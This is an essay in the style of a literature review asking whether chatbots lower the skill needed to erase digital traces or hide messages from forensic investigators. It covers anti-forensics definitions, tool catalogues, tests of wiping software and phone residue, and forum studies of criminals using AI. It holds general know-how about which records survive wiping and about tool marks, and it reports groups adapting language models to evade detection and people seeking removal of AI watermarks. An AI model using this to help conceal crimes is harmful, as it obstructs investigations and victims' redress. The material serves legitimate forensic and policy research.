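# Do chatbots make it easier to hide a crime? What the anti-forensics literature predicts about trace removal and steganography

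## What anti-forensics is, and the prediction to be tested

People who commit an offence often try to get rid of the evidence, much of which is now on computers and phones. Researchers call such attempts anti-forensics, and have studied them for some twenty years, mainly through the software that people use to delete, hide or falsify data. A new question is whether general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT will make it easier for someone with no technical training to remove the traces of an act or conceal a message, and whether the findings about older software help to predict the answer.

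*Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) uses a smart-card lock on an office door as its running example. The lock's software records each new card registration in both a text log and a database of card holders. Suppose an employee registers a card for a friend who has no business in the building, then deletes the line from the log. Deleting the line takes no training, but the employee needs some knowledge of the system to realise that the database holds a second record. Making the two records agree also takes care, because an examiner looks for inconsistencies such as a card holder who appears in the database but never in the log. Even if the records agree, a colleague who saw the friend walk in can still report it.

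Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cybercrime Detection and Digital Forensics Investigations with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that criminals could use language models to evade forensic analysis, or to commit a cybercrime "without any digital knowledge". They raise this in their introduction as a possibility, not a measured result. The worry is older than chatbots. In 2007 *Tools Fight Forensics*, a Dark Reading news report on free concealment software, quoted the security executive Paul Henry, who thought that most criminals still made mistakes that investigators could use, but that a smarter person could now easily find a tool to cover the tracks. If he was right, most criminals kept making mistakes even when concealment tools were easy to find, which is a difficulty for the prediction that chatbots will make crimes easier to hide.

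### Definitions, and four ways to frustrate an investigator

Digital forensics is the branch of forensic science that finds, acquires, analyses and reports on electronically stored data, usually for use in court. It relies on traces, which *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes as remnants of a presence or activity. An investigator can use a trace to narrow a pool of suspects, test a hypothesis about what one suspect did, or link several cases to the same person. A trace that does not help find a suspect may still be good evidence against one the police have found by other means.

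*Anti-forensics* (Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger, 2016) lists fourteen definitions of the term. The two definitions that have most influenced how researchers categorize the field both came from Purdue University in 2006. Rogers's one-page summary, *Anti-Forensics*, defines the term as attempts to damage the "existence, amount and/or quality of evidence from a crime scene", or to make the evidence difficult or impossible to examine. Harris (2006), who wanted a definition the whole field could share, defined it as any attempt to "compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process".

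The definitions by Rogers and Harris largely overlap, but Rogers starts from the crime scene and the evidence in it, while Harris starts from the process that the evidence has to serve. According to the review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), Harris did so because one earlier definition omitted the analysis of evidence and another ignored the forensic process. Under Harris's definition, someone who leaves a file intact but makes courts stop trusting it has practised anti-forensics, because the file has lost its usefulness. Both definitions cover attempts, so a failed deletion also counts.

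Rogers sorted the methods into four families, which much of the later work still uses. Data hiding leaves data on the device but keeps the investigator from reading or noticing it. It includes encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, and steganography, which hides the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking material such as a photograph. Artifact wiping destroys files, logs and other records. Trail obfuscation leaves records in place but alters or confuses them, so that the investigator follows them to the wrong person or to nobody. Attacks on forensic tools and processes make the investigator's software fail, slow down or produce false results, which makes the findings less credible.

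Harris divided the field differently, into destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Neale and colleagues prefer this list because some of the alternative categories, such as trail obfuscation and attacks on the forensic process, overlap. Harris lists counterfeiting separately, whereas Conlan and colleagues, who extended Rogers's scheme, put data fabrication (making false records) under trail obfuscation. Anyone who adds up results by Rogers's families will therefore combine obscuring true records with inventing false ones, and chatbots may well affect these to different degrees.

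Under the stricter definition of anti-forensics, whether an act belongs to any of the families depends on intent. Schneider and colleagues contrast a cloud company that deletes old data to save money with a hacker who runs a tool to delete log files. Although the company's deletions also make investigations harder, only the hacker's count as anti-forensics. By the same test, the encryption that modern phones turn on by default doesn't count. Conlan and colleagues use a broader definition that includes software not designed to hinder investigators, such as virtual private networks. The stricter definition suits this report's question better because a person who asks a chatbot how to clear a laptop before selling it is protecting their privacy, and counting such requests as attempts to hide a crime would badly inflate an estimate.

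### The literature as a body of evidence

Researchers know about concealment software from catalogues of tools, experiments on those tools and reviews of the experiments. Conlan and colleagues catalogued 308 tools. They hoped to capture the most frequently used software, so they searched the web and open-source repositories with phrases such as "most popular anti-digital forensic tools". They recorded each tool's function, platform, developer and country of origin where they could find them.

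Of the 308 tools in the catalogue, 153 hide data, 127 of them by encryption and 16 by steganography. Another 113 wipe data, and 38 obscure trails, nearly all of them peer-to-peer file-sharing programs. Only 4 attack forensic tools, and 2 fabricate data. Conlan and colleagues could identify the type of developer for 155 tools, of which 98 came from commercial firms. By 2016 people could already choose among dozens of finished wiping programs, so a forecast that chatbots will open up access to such software starts from the wrong baseline. There were few tools for people who wanted to forge records.

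The catalogue covers the supply of tools, but not how many offenders used them or how well they did with them. The academic literature doesn't fill this gap. Conlan and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 2% of 500 digital forensics papers dealt with anti-forensics, and they suspect that much of the innovation happens outside universities. They also computed digital fingerprints for 2,780 installation files and compared them with the US government's reference library of known software. Only 423 matched, so an examiner who relied on that library alone would have failed to recognise most of the files.

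Two systematic reviews from 2026 cover the research papers. One is by Schneider and colleagues, and the other, by Okoye, Karim and colleagues in *SoK*, has a particular focus on phones. The two teams selected papers in quite different ways.

| | Schneider and colleagues | Okoye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | ScienceDirect, IEEE Xplore, ACM Digital Library | Scopus, with Google Scholar for following up citations |
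| Text searched | Full text | Titles, abstracts and keywords |
| Date of search | Ended July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Publication dates of included papers | 2004 to 2024 | 2005 to December 2024 |
| Initial results | 12,853 | 798 |
| Left after screening of titles and abstracts | 1,680 | 240 |
| Final collection | 123 papers | 197 studies |

Schneider and colleagues ran the larger search but kept fewer papers because their criteria were stricter. A paper had to be explicitly and mainly about anti-forensics, and they dropped uncited papers from before 2023. Okoye and colleagues left out publications from 2025, to avoid counting an incomplete year, and added seven studies by following citations. They extracted about 938 mentions of techniques from their 197 studies. One researcher classified most of the mentions, and the team did not formally measure whether a second person would have classified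 them the same way.

Neither collection contains much about AI, and what there is has little to do with chatbots. Schneider and colleagues found no anti-forensics papers on the forensic examination of AI systems, and none on the use of AI in forensics. They write that when forensic researchers take up language models, they mostly do so to support investigators with tasks such as drafting reports. They also excluded deepfakes, because papers on them often lack a legal or investigative setting. Okoye and colleagues found 18 studies in which AI is the means of anti-forensics. All 18 deal with images and other media, and none covers a person asking a chatbot for advice about a computer. Twelve are about fooling automated detectors, five about generating false content and three about removing the marks that manipulation leaves, with two studies counted twice.

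This omission is weak evidence either way. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, research takes time to reach print, and both collections stop in 2024, too early to include the warning by Sanna and colleagues. The reviews do record what earlier tools did and failed to do, and one may argue by analogy from that record. But Okoye and colleagues caution that their collection reflects what researchers chose to study, not how common a technique is among offenders. The same caution applies to the counts of papers by technique, where falsification ranks high.

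### Taking the prediction apart

The prediction is that general-purpose chatbots will mainly lower the expertise needed to remove traces and conceal messages. As stated, it is too loose to test, partly because "expertise" covers several abilities that a person can have or lack separately.

Operating skill is the ability to run a given program correctly, while knowledge of traces is knowing which records an action has left and where they are held. According to Garfinkel's 2007 survey, *Anti-Forensics*, operating skill was not scarce, because overwriting tools "require little training to run" and came with most operating systems. Garfinkel thought the real challenge, even for the people who write such tools, was to determine which data to overwrite. Erasing a whole disk is relatively easy, but erasing only the sensitive material can be extremely difficult. Tests of commercial products had found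 sensitive information left behind, and a user who relies on a program to choose what to erase will leave behind whatever its developers missed.

Anti-forensics also takes care, meaning the ability to apply skill and knowledge over many steps without a slip. Schneider and colleagues describe controlled experiments with students and professionals that tested how hard it is to falsify browser and memory traces without anyone noticing. It proved difficult because each change created inconsistencies that required further changes. The experiments concern falsification, so they do not prove that plain deletion requires the same care. But the employee with the door log would need some of it if the deletion had to go unnoticed.

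A chatbot might help with all of this, but not equally. Explaining how to start a program only replaces a manual. Telling a person which records a particular action left on a particular machine would help much more, if the answer was correct. It is harder for a written answer to make someone careful, because they still have to carry out the steps themselves, often in a hurry. A study that found chatbots good at explaining software would therefore settle only the least interesting part of the prediction.

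The prediction is also ambiguous about what is supposed to increase. Let *N* be the number of offenders, *a* the share who try to remove traces, and *p* the share of those attempts that succeed. The number of successful concealments is then *N* × *a* × *p*. As an invented example, take 1,000 offenders, of whom 100 try and 20 succeed. Suppose that chatbots encourage another 100 to try, and 10 of them succeed. Successes rise from 20 to 30, failures rise from 80 to 170, and the success rate falls from 20% to 15%. A wave of cases with signs of wiping software would therefore be evidence that *a* had risen, but it would not confirm the prediction. The skill barrier, meaning the expertise a person must have before an attempt is likely to succeed, concerns *p* among people who know little.

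Case files are a poor guide to *p* because a concealment that works completely may never enter them. Uplift is the better measure. To measure it, researchers give people of similar ability the same task with and without AI assistance and compare the results. Such a study must define success. Garfinkel, following earlier work by Liu and Brown, distinguishes four goals of anti-forensics: to prevent anyone from detecting that an event took place, to disrupt the collection of information, to use up the examiner's time, and to cast doubt on a forensic report or testimony. A clumsy wipe can waste an examiner's week and still fail entirely to keep the event secret.

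"Mainly" is the hardest part of the prediction to satisfy because it implies a comparison. Even if chatbots lowered the skill barrier for deletion somewhat, the prediction would be wrong if they helped people who fabricate records more. It would also be wrong if most of the gain went to experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, or if the main effect was to create new evidence against the offender.

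Wyss and colleagues give an example of such mixed effects in image-based sexual abuse, comparing four kinds of offence before and after generative AI. When a perpetrator generates an image from public photographs, the image lacks the clues that a real recording would contain, such as a recognisable room, and the perpetrator need not have been near the survivor. However, the software leaves new traces on the perpetrator's device and the provider's servers. These traces help to test a hypothesis about a known suspect, but they are much less useful for finding one, because investigators often need a suspect before they can get access to them. Wyss and colleagues judge that the changes favour perpetrators overall. Their position paper reasons from illustrative scenarios, without figures from cases, and it covers image generators rather than chatbots that give advice. It does establish that AI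 can change an offence so that it leaves less evidence, without anyone setting out to remove a trace. Under the strict test of intent, this is not anti-forensics, so the prediction does not cover it.

It also matters whether the AI system advises or acts. A chatbot that answers questions can supply knowledge, but the person must still run the software, notice when something has gone wrong and stop in time. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could run the software and perhaps catch some of the mistakes. It could also inspect the machine instead of relying on the user's description, though its actions may leave records there or with the company that runs the agent. We can therefore infer little about agents from experiments on advice. If people in an experiment followed a chatbot's instructions badly, we still wouldn't know how an agent would have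 done on the same task.

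## First view: chatbots continue what easy tools began

Hiding something on a computer once took a good understanding of the machine. Over the years, programmers put more and more of that understanding into software that anyone could run. On the first view, chatbots continue this trend. Programs already do the wiping and encrypting, but an untrained person still has to choose the right ones and combine them sensibly, and a chatbot can explain how.

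### From specialists to packaged software

By the mid-2000s, people who worked on concealment software thought that it was already available to non-specialists. The security consultants Liu and Brown (2006) wrote in their conference slides, *Bleeding-Edge Anti-Forensics*, that it was "no longer the preserve of the expert." One of their examples is the packer, a program that compresses and disguises another program so that an examiner must take it apart to learn what it does. They noted that this takes highly specialised skill, but using a packer doesn't. The software had therefore shifted the need for expertise from the person hiding something to the person looking for it.

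A year later, *How Online Criminals Make Themselves Tough to Find, Near Impossible to Nab* (Berinato, 2007) reported the same change from the investigators' side. It opens with an investigator at a credit services company who traced a cluster of fraudulent card purchases to an aquarium. A song that an employee there had downloaded over lunch contained a rootkit, which is software that gives an intruder hidden control of a computer. The intruder captured every card transaction for two years, and the investigator never expected to find out who it was. The investigator said many of these things were now "hobby level," whereas five years earlier you could count on one hand the people who could do them.

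Berinato gives no count of cases. Most of the people Berinato quotes sold security services or had written concealment tools, so they had some interest in making the problem sound large. The aquarium case doesn't show that the intruder was a hobbyist either. Garfinkel was more cautious in a 2007 survey from the same spring, writing that many of the newer techniques still seemed confined to researchers, with occasional reports of use by technically sophisticated criminals.

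The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate simple tools from advanced ones. Garfinkel's point that people needed little training applied to overwriting programs, not to the newer techniques. Berinato wrote that the most common anti-forensic tools were also the most mundane, such as encryption and private network connections. This history supports the claim that packaged tools made basic operations easy for almost anyone, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary offenders had mastered the advanced ones.

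Legitimate demand drove much of this packaging. Companies need to clear old disks and protect data, and in the catalogue by Conlan and colleagues, commercial firms made most of the tools whose developers could be identified. Ordinary people also had growing reason to care about deleted files. Garfinkel (2005) observed in a magazine column, *Antiforensic Tools*, that forensic software was fast becoming standard in lawsuits between companies and disciplinary proceedings against employees.

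*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces a similar change in online crime over four decades. In the 1980s a few skilled people built their own tools. In the 1990s beginners started to use tools others had built, often with little idea of how they worked. Sellers then found that their customers couldn't configure the products, and a second market grew up to help them. Eventually it became more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service, so customers no longer had to operate anything.

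The market in customer assistance is the closest precedent for a chatbot. It arose because people could have a tool without being able to use it well, and they would pay for help.

### Encryption that nobody has to switch on

The easiest anti-forensic tools require no action from the user. In 2007 Garfinkel expected the makers of consumer operating systems to include high-quality anti-forensic technology to protect privacy, as phone makers soon did, and he thought this would make any attempt to ban it futile.

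Conlan and colleagues describe the best-known case. After the attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, in which 14 people died, investigators recovered an iPhone 5C that the county had issued to one of the attackers. A four-digit code locked the phone, which encrypted its contents and would erase itself after several wrong guesses. The FBI went to court to make Apple help, and investigators eventually got the data by exploiting a flaw that was not publicly known. Someone who could set a four-digit code had protection that the FBI struggled to get past, without needing to know anything about encryption.

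Default encryption falls outside the stricter definition of anti-forensics, but it shows that a skill barrier can disappear without a chatbot. In 1995, anyone who wanted to keep the contents of files from an investigator had to find an encryption program, learn to use it and remember to use it every time. On a modern phone, the manufacturer has already set up encryption, so the user doesn't have to do any of this.

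Default phone encryption supports the first view's account of how barriers fall, but it also limits what chatbots can add, because they can't greatly reduce the expertise needed to encrypt a phone that already encrypts itself. Any large effect must come from tasks that people still have to choose to do. Many such tasks remain, since encryption hides the content of data but usually not its existence. Garfinkel pointed out that encrypted data is easy to recognise and may itself attract unwanted attention.

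### What a chatbot might add

When programmers package a technique as a tool, other people can use it without understanding how it works. Users must still know that the tool exists, judge whether it suits their situation, and combine it with other steps. According to the first view, chatbots make this choosing and combining easier, just as packaging made each tool easier to run.

The comparison between chatbots and easy tools has some merit. Before chatbots, an untrained person could search the web, but the pages they found were written about other people's computers and problems. They could ask on a forum, but that meant waiting for an answer and telling strangers what they wanted to do. A chatbot responds at once to a description in plain language, and the person can ask it to explain any word they don't understand.

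The comparison is most persuasive for people outside the criminal underground. If chatbots make help with hiding a crime available to everyone, people who had no such help before should gain the most. A regular on a hacking forum could already turn to sellers, guides and more experienced acquaintances. An employee who wanted to hide a card entry in the office door log had none of these, and was unlikely to use the assistance market that Hughes and colleagues describe.

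### Why a clumsy attempt can still succeed

Imperfect concealment can still help an offender. Of the four goals that Garfinkel credits to Liu and Brown, only the first, keeping the event itself secret, requires that nobody notice anything. A sceptic might object that beginners will make mistakes even with a chatbot, but those mistakes would not necessarily defeat the other three goals.

An offender can achieve another of the goals, using up the examiner's time, even when all the evidence survives. Liu and Brown wrote, "Forensics takes time. Time is money." After an intrusion, a business must decide when to stop analysing its computers and rebuild them, and the attacker can make it stop sooner by making the analysis more expensive. Liu later told Berinato that business leaders were unwilling to pay $400 an hour ($16,000 for a 40-hour week) for forensic work that would bring them nothing in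 return. Berinato concluded that raising this expense was the main function of anti-forensics, and that creating doubt in court was secondary because most cases never got that far.

Police forces also have limited time to examine each computer. The Grugq, a developer of concealment tools, told Berinato that hackers used to follow a "17-hour rule". Forensic officers in London supposedly had two eight-hour days to examine a computer, so an attack only had to take 17 hours to unravel. Backlogs of 18 months had since left the officers even less time for each machine.

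The rule is hacker lore from a single source, but it illustrates how a poor attempt can work when an examiner's time is limited. Suppose an examiner has 16 hours and a clumsy attempt adds 6 hours of work. The examiner will still finish a case that would otherwise take 5 hours, but not one that would otherwise take 12. An unskilled person can't tell which kind of case theirs is, but across many cases some clumsy attempts will succeed because the examiner runs out of time.

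How many investigations are dropped depends on the crime. A company can write off a loss, and an overstretched police unit may put aside a minor fraud. The aquarium investigator, a former homicide detective, told Berinato that in a murder investigation "there is no second place" and that detectives come at the case from every angle. Delay is therefore more likely to work in cases that investigators are willing to drop.

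### The costs and benefits of concealment

The economics of crime treats offending as a choice in which people compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. The decision to conceal can be put in the same way. The formula here is a simple illustration and doesn't come from any of the authors above. Concealment pays when:

(fall in the chance of conviction) × (loss if convicted) > effort + expected penalty for being caught concealing

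This example uses invented numbers, all in the same units. Suppose a conviction is a loss of 100 to the offender, and concealment reduces the chance of conviction from 0.5 to 0.4. The benefit of concealment is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. It isn't worthwhile for a novice who would need 12 units of effort to work out what to do, but it becomes worthwhile if a chatbot reduces the effort to 2. Suppose a court might also punish the attempt itself, with a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 12, which brings the total loss to 14, and concealment is no longer worthwhile.

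| Invented case | Benefit | Effort | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without a chatbot | 10 | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Novice with a chatbot | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Novice with a chatbot, who may be punished for concealing | 10 | 2 | 12 | −4 |
| Expert without a chatbot | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Expert with a chatbot | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The two expert rows give the best reason to think that the main effect would be to lower the expertise needed. The chatbot saves the expert some work, but the expert was going to conceal the crime anyway. Only the novice makes a different decision. If chatbots mostly save effort, most of the additional attempts should come from people who previously knew too little to try.

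Advice that saves effort can change behaviour only where the benefit of concealment is larger than the expected penalty. In the example, the benefit is 10, so with an expected penalty of 12, concealment would not be worthwhile even if it took no effort. How large the penalty is in practice and how much of the evidence an offender can reach are separate questions.

Saving effort may also raise *a*, the share of offenders who try, without raising *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. A novice's attempt may well reduce the chance of conviction by less than an expert's. If the reduction is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the benefit is 1, which doesn't justify even 2 units of effort. The novice may still try, because people act on the benefit they expect, and a chatbot's fluent answer could make them expect too much.

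There is little evidence on the size of the reduction. Garfinkel only hypothesised that, other things being equal, attackers who use anti-forensic technology are caught less often because law enforcement has limited resources. The cases in Berinato suggest that the effect could often be small, since digital evidence rarely led to the capture of suspects in the major computer crimes of the time. In two cases, the evidence included a recording that wiping a computer would not have removed. A friend's recorded phone call led to one conviction for spam. In the theft of more than 45 million card records from the retailer TJX, the only arrests by May 2007 resulted from purchases of expensive gift cards that store cameras had recorded.

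### Police and security agencies on AI

Europol, the EU police agency, endorses parts of this argument in its annual report on cybercrime, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). The report says that accessible AI tools make it easier to become a cybercriminal. It also says that communities of child sexual exploitation offenders, fraud networks and ransomware groups are using generative AI to try to improve their operational security, meaning the precautions that keep them from being identified. Criminals can also adapt a language model by giving it material such as guides to setting up infrastructure that investigators will not detect.

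These are organised groups with servers to hide and people to run them. Their use of AI is evidence that chatbots have some value for concealment, but not that a beginner could get the same value. It may even suggest that a beginner couldn't, since adapting a model with specialist guides takes skills a beginner is unlikely to have.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been more explicit about novices. In January 2024 it judged that AI makes it easier for inexperienced criminals to gain access to systems and gather information. In May 2025 it thought it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would enable a wider range of attackers to break in. Both judgements are about getting into a system, and an attacker who gets better at that may be no better at covering their tracks afterwards.

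Figures from the AI companies have a similar emphasis. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was building offensive tools such as malware. The sample is of little use for studying ordinary offenders, because a person who has committed an offence offline and asks how to clear a browser history looks like any other customer and is unlikely to be banned for hacking.

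The warning by Sanna and colleagues about evading forensic analysis comes closer to this argument, but it is only a warning. Someone may have published the whole argument as it applies to unskilled people who remove traces. The version here is pieced together from the history of easy tools, the economics of investigation, and official forecasts about other criminal tasks.

### Did beginners on crime forums benefit?

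The weakest step is the analogy, which assumes that if packaged software helped beginners, advice on choosing and combining software will help them too. No one has tested this on trace removal by observing offenders, but Hughes and colleagues provide a good test from a related field. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground cybercrime forums, dating from ChatGPT's release to December 2025. A computer program sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed a sample of 3,203. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

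Hughes and colleagues found very few signs of beginners on the forums using a chatbot to do what once required skill, although the analogy predicts many such cases. AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program, by replacing web searches and reference sheets. Low-skilled users got little from them compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Forum members explained that you had to know what to ask for and enough to notice when the answer was wrong. On the topic nearest to concealment, the researchers found no credible account of a language model making remote-control malware harder to detect, although users had argued about it heatedly.

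Models have improved a great deal since most of those threads were written, so the later data matter more. Hughes and colleagues extended the collection to July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. From January onwards, forum members took up Claude for programming on a large scale, as the software industry did, but newcomers' complaints indicated that producing anything useful still took substantial expertise. Demand also grew for services tied to AI. These included a small example of trace removal, as at least some people wanted a service to remove the watermarks that mainstream models add to images.

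One weakness of forum posts as evidence is that someone who has found an effective method may keep quiet about it, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a person who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain status and customers, so real successes should have been more visible. This is a reasonable answer for people who sell malware, but it is less convincing for concealment, because someone who successfully hides a crime often has nothing to sell and a strong reason to stay silent.

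The forums also differ from the setting that matters most to the prediction. Writing working malware is harder than following a few instructions on a laptop, so beginners might do better at the easier task. And forum members already had plenty of scripts and advice, which the office employee doesn't have, so a chatbot had less to add. The results therefore make the analogy less likely to hold, but they don't refute it.

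They do suggest where it might fail. The developer of a packaged tool makes decisions for every user in advance and can test them before release. A chatbot offers suggestions, but the user must describe the situation correctly, choose the suggestions that apply and carry them out. Packaged tools had faults too, but a beginner could run one without first working out what to ask.

Image generators differ from chatbots that give instructions because they do the whole task themselves. In 2023 a seller on one forum offered to turn pictures of women into fake nudes for a dollar each, which suggests that buyers couldn't easily make them alone. In early 2026, users of the image generator Grok produced sexualised images of real people without any specialist adaptation. Hughes and colleagues distinguish sharply between a model that takes real effort to misuse and one that any untrained person can misuse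 at scale. By the same reasoning, an agent that inspected a computer and removed the traces itself would be much more like the easy tools of 2007 than a chatbot that explains what to do is. Up to July 2026, the forum discussions of agents were mostly about routine administration and running bots.

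## Second view: running the tools was never the hard part

Someone can accept that the tools have long been easy to use and still expect chatbots to change very little. If almost anyone could run a wiping program by 2007, the difficulty of running one can't be why evidence has remained available to investigators since then. A chatbot that explains the program makes an already easy task easier. On this second view, more offenders will try to remove traces because trying takes less effort (*a* rises), but the share of attempts that succeed will stay roughly the same (*p* doesn't rise).

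This view starts from Garfinkel's remark that overwriting data is easy but deciding which data to overwrite is difficult. According to Burke and Craiger's *Assessing Trace Evidence Left by Secure Deletion Programs* (2006), ordinary deletion on the Windows systems of the time marked a file's space as available and changed one character of its name in the directory, but left its contents untouched. A wiping tool overwrites the contents, but the system may still hold metadata, such as the file's name, size and dates, and the program that opened the file may have made temporary copies. The user didn't ask for these records and rarely sees them.

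*Disk Wiping By Any Other Name*, a column in Communications of the ACM, reports a test of wiping utilities. The columnists copied a set of files onto memory cards, deleted them, ran a different utility on each card and looked for remnants. Only one product removed enough to satisfy them. To trust the usual method, a user would have to work out exactly where the system had put the data, and the columnists thought it "unreasonable to expect users to have that level of awareness".

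### Tests of wiping software

By 2005, more than a dozen commercial packages promised to permanently erase files and records of computer activity. *Evaluating Commercial Counter-Forensic Tools* (Geiger, 2005) reviewed six of them and found shortfalls that could allow an examiner to recover significant evidence. *Counter-Forensic Privacy Tools* (Geiger and Cranor, 2005), which used forensic software to evaluate six packages, and *Scrubbing Stubborn Data* (Geiger and Cranor, 2006) also reported significant shortfalls. All three publications seem to draw on the same round of tests, so it is safer to count them as one result.

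The 2006 article also raises the question of how much protection anyone can realistically expect when software keeps changing and testing takes "tremendous resources". A developer who has found every record that one version of a program keeps must check again when the next version comes out. A chatbot trained on descriptions of the old version may give outdated advice, and searching the web will help only if someone has already examined the new version and published the results.

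In a narrower test, Burke and Craiger put a single text file on a floppy disk, had each of five programs erase it, and compared the disk before and after. They repeated this five times per program, using the default settings because they assumed most users would. All five programs erased the file's contents, but most left an identifiable pattern. With some programs, an examiner could still learn the file's name and size, and when the user had created and deleted it. Two of the programs behaved almost identically, so the test effectively covered four designs. One of the five was the product that had satisfied the columnists, and it left a conspicuous kind of mark that none of the others did.

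Geiger found recoverable evidence, whereas Burke and Craiger found the contents gone, because the programs were good at overwriting data but much worse at choosing what to overwrite. Burke and Craiger told each program which file to erase, while the packages Geiger tested also had to find the records of a person's activity across a whole computer.

Some programs are designed to avoid the choice by overwriting all the space that the system lists as free, including anything the user deleted earlier. Garfinkel and Malan (2006), in *One Big File Is Not Enough*, tested this on several file systems, the schemes computers use to organise a disk. On each, they wrote 1,760 numbered files with recognisable contents, deleted 1,280, overwrote the free space and searched for what remained. Almost all the deleted contents were gone on some file systems, but a good deal survived on others, and in one case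 they recovered 248 complete files. The method rarely removed file names. Success therefore depended on the file system, and few ordinary users would have known which one they had.

Researchers often test such programs at their default settings. Hadfield, Ahern and colleagues (2006) justify this in *A Methodology for the Examination of the Effectiveness of Secure Erasure Tools* by assuming that a person with the technical knowledge to customise an erasure program wouldn't rely on one to remove evidence. Tests at default settings therefore show roughly what a novice gets without help. They are a poorer guide to what a novice would get with help, because a chatbot can easily advise them to check the settings.

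Later tests of five products for Windows 7 used a similar design, with identical data on each system and a comparison of the disk before and after. They found information useful to examiners for every product, although the effects varied. Unlike most of the other tests, *The Effectiveness of Internet Activity Erasure Tools to Protect Privacy* (Cusack, Woodward and colleagues, 2013) compared eight erasure tools, again at their default settings, with the delete functions built into three web browsers. After the same browsing on copies of one virtual computer, the researchers looked for four kinds of browser record.

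The tools did almost no better than the browsers alone. Only one removed all four kinds of record from all three browsers, and even that one deleted the data without overwriting it, so the data remained recoverable. An offender who installed one of these tools would have gained little and, according to Cusack and colleagues, would also have left traces of the tool itself on the computer.

### Have the tools become good enough?

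One of the more recent tests, in Horsman's *Digital Tool Marks (DTMs)* (2019), fits the second view least well. Horsman took eight free programs from a consumer article on the best data-erasing apps and used them to wipe six test files on two file systems. By default, one very popular program only deleted files in the ordinary way, so a user could believe they were gone when an examiner could still recover them. Once set to wipe, however, all eight programs made the contents unrecoverable. The popular program was also the most thorough of the tools that Cusack and colleagues tested, and its default setting may explain why they could still recover the data.

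Horsman suspects that many older tools used ordinary deletion while advertising it as wiping, and that developers have since learned to do better. Horsman warns that examiners can no longer rely on people misusing wiping tools to make file contents recoverable. This is a point in favor of the first view. For a person who only wants to destroy the contents of files they can already identify, free software had made success likely by 2019, before the release of ChatGPT. Where a default setting was the only obstacle, a little advice on operating the program would have been enough to overcome it.

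But Horsman, like Burke and Craiger, began with files the tester had already chosen. The test shows that overwriting had become reliable, but not that users or programs had become better at finding what to overwrite. Even after the contents were destroyed, Horsman could still recover the original names of files wiped by four of the eight programs on one file system and by all eight on the other.

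None of these researchers observed offenders, so their tests don't measure how many people will try to hide a crime. On that question, the second view has to rely on the first view's model, in which less effort means more attempts. Experience with older products suggests that the number of attempts doesn't depend much on how well the tools work. In 2005, the Financial Cryptography blog asked why commercial erasure tools sold so well when Geiger had found so many failures. It suggested that neither buyers nor sellers could tell a good security product from a bad one, so the products sold to people who believed the advertising.

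Someone who follows a chatbot's advice may be in the same position. After wiping a laptop, they see an empty folder whether or not an examiner could still find something. People usually get better at a task by noticing their mistakes, but an offender may not learn of this one until the trial. If chatbots give confident answers that omit some of the records, more people will probably believe, wrongly, that they have succeeded.

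### What survives on phones

The tests so far mostly concern desktop computers. Okoye and colleagues drew on 18 studies of phones to collect 93 observations of evidence that survived attempts to conceal it. They conclude that anti-forensics on phones "displaces rather than erases" evidence. Apps and operating systems keep their own records, and some of these outlast the one the user removed. About 29% of the observations came from parts of the phone that belong to the operating system, including records that ordinary apps can't delete.

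Okoye and colleagues also describe Ghost, an encrypted messaging platform for organised crime that police from several countries dismantled in September 2024. Its modified phones offered self-destructing messages and remote wiping, but investigators still recovered critical evidence from the phones they seized. The people who designed Ghost had far more expertise than a novice with a chatbot. But one case isn't enough to tell how often such systems fail, and police rarely announce when they recover nothing from a phone.

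Okoye and colleagues selected their studies in a way that weakens the general finding. They started with 31 studies that dealt only with phones and excluded 4 that hadn't evaluated an anti-forensic technique. Of the remaining 27, they dropped 9 that had no measurable residual outcomes. All 18 remaining studies found surviving evidence because that was the condition for including them.

If the nine studies looked for surviving evidence and found none, then 18 of 27 studies, or 67%, found some. If they never looked, the true share could be as high as 100%. Both figures describe studies and don't give the chance that a particular person's attempt will fail. Researchers who look for recoverable evidence may also be more likely to publish when they find it.

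The 93 observations vary a lot in other ways. By the review's coding, only ten of the 18 studies involved wiping, and the rest covered such things as hidden data and modified operating systems. An observation might be a recovered message or just a sign that someone had installed an app. The review lists persistence as not reported for more than half of the studies, so it is unclear whether the evidence would have lasted until an examiner received the phone. Android accounts for 84 of the 93 observations. The observations are good evidence that removal on phones is often incomplete, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

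### Tool marks

A crowbar can leave scratches on a window frame that an examiner later matches to the crowbar. Horsman applies this idea to software, where a digital tool mark is a trace left by the concealment program itself, such as a characteristic pattern in what remains of a file's directory entry. Seven of the eight programs Horsman tested left notable marks on each file system. A program can therefore destroy all of a document's contents and still leave evidence that something was destroyed, so *p* depends heavily on whether the offender also wants to hide the destruction.

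A mark may show that wiping took place and which program did it, even if the user has since removed that program. It may also show when the wipe happened, which Horsman could establish for five of the eight programs on one file system and six on the other. According to Geiger, identifying the program can also guide the search for what it left behind, because each program has its own weaknesses.

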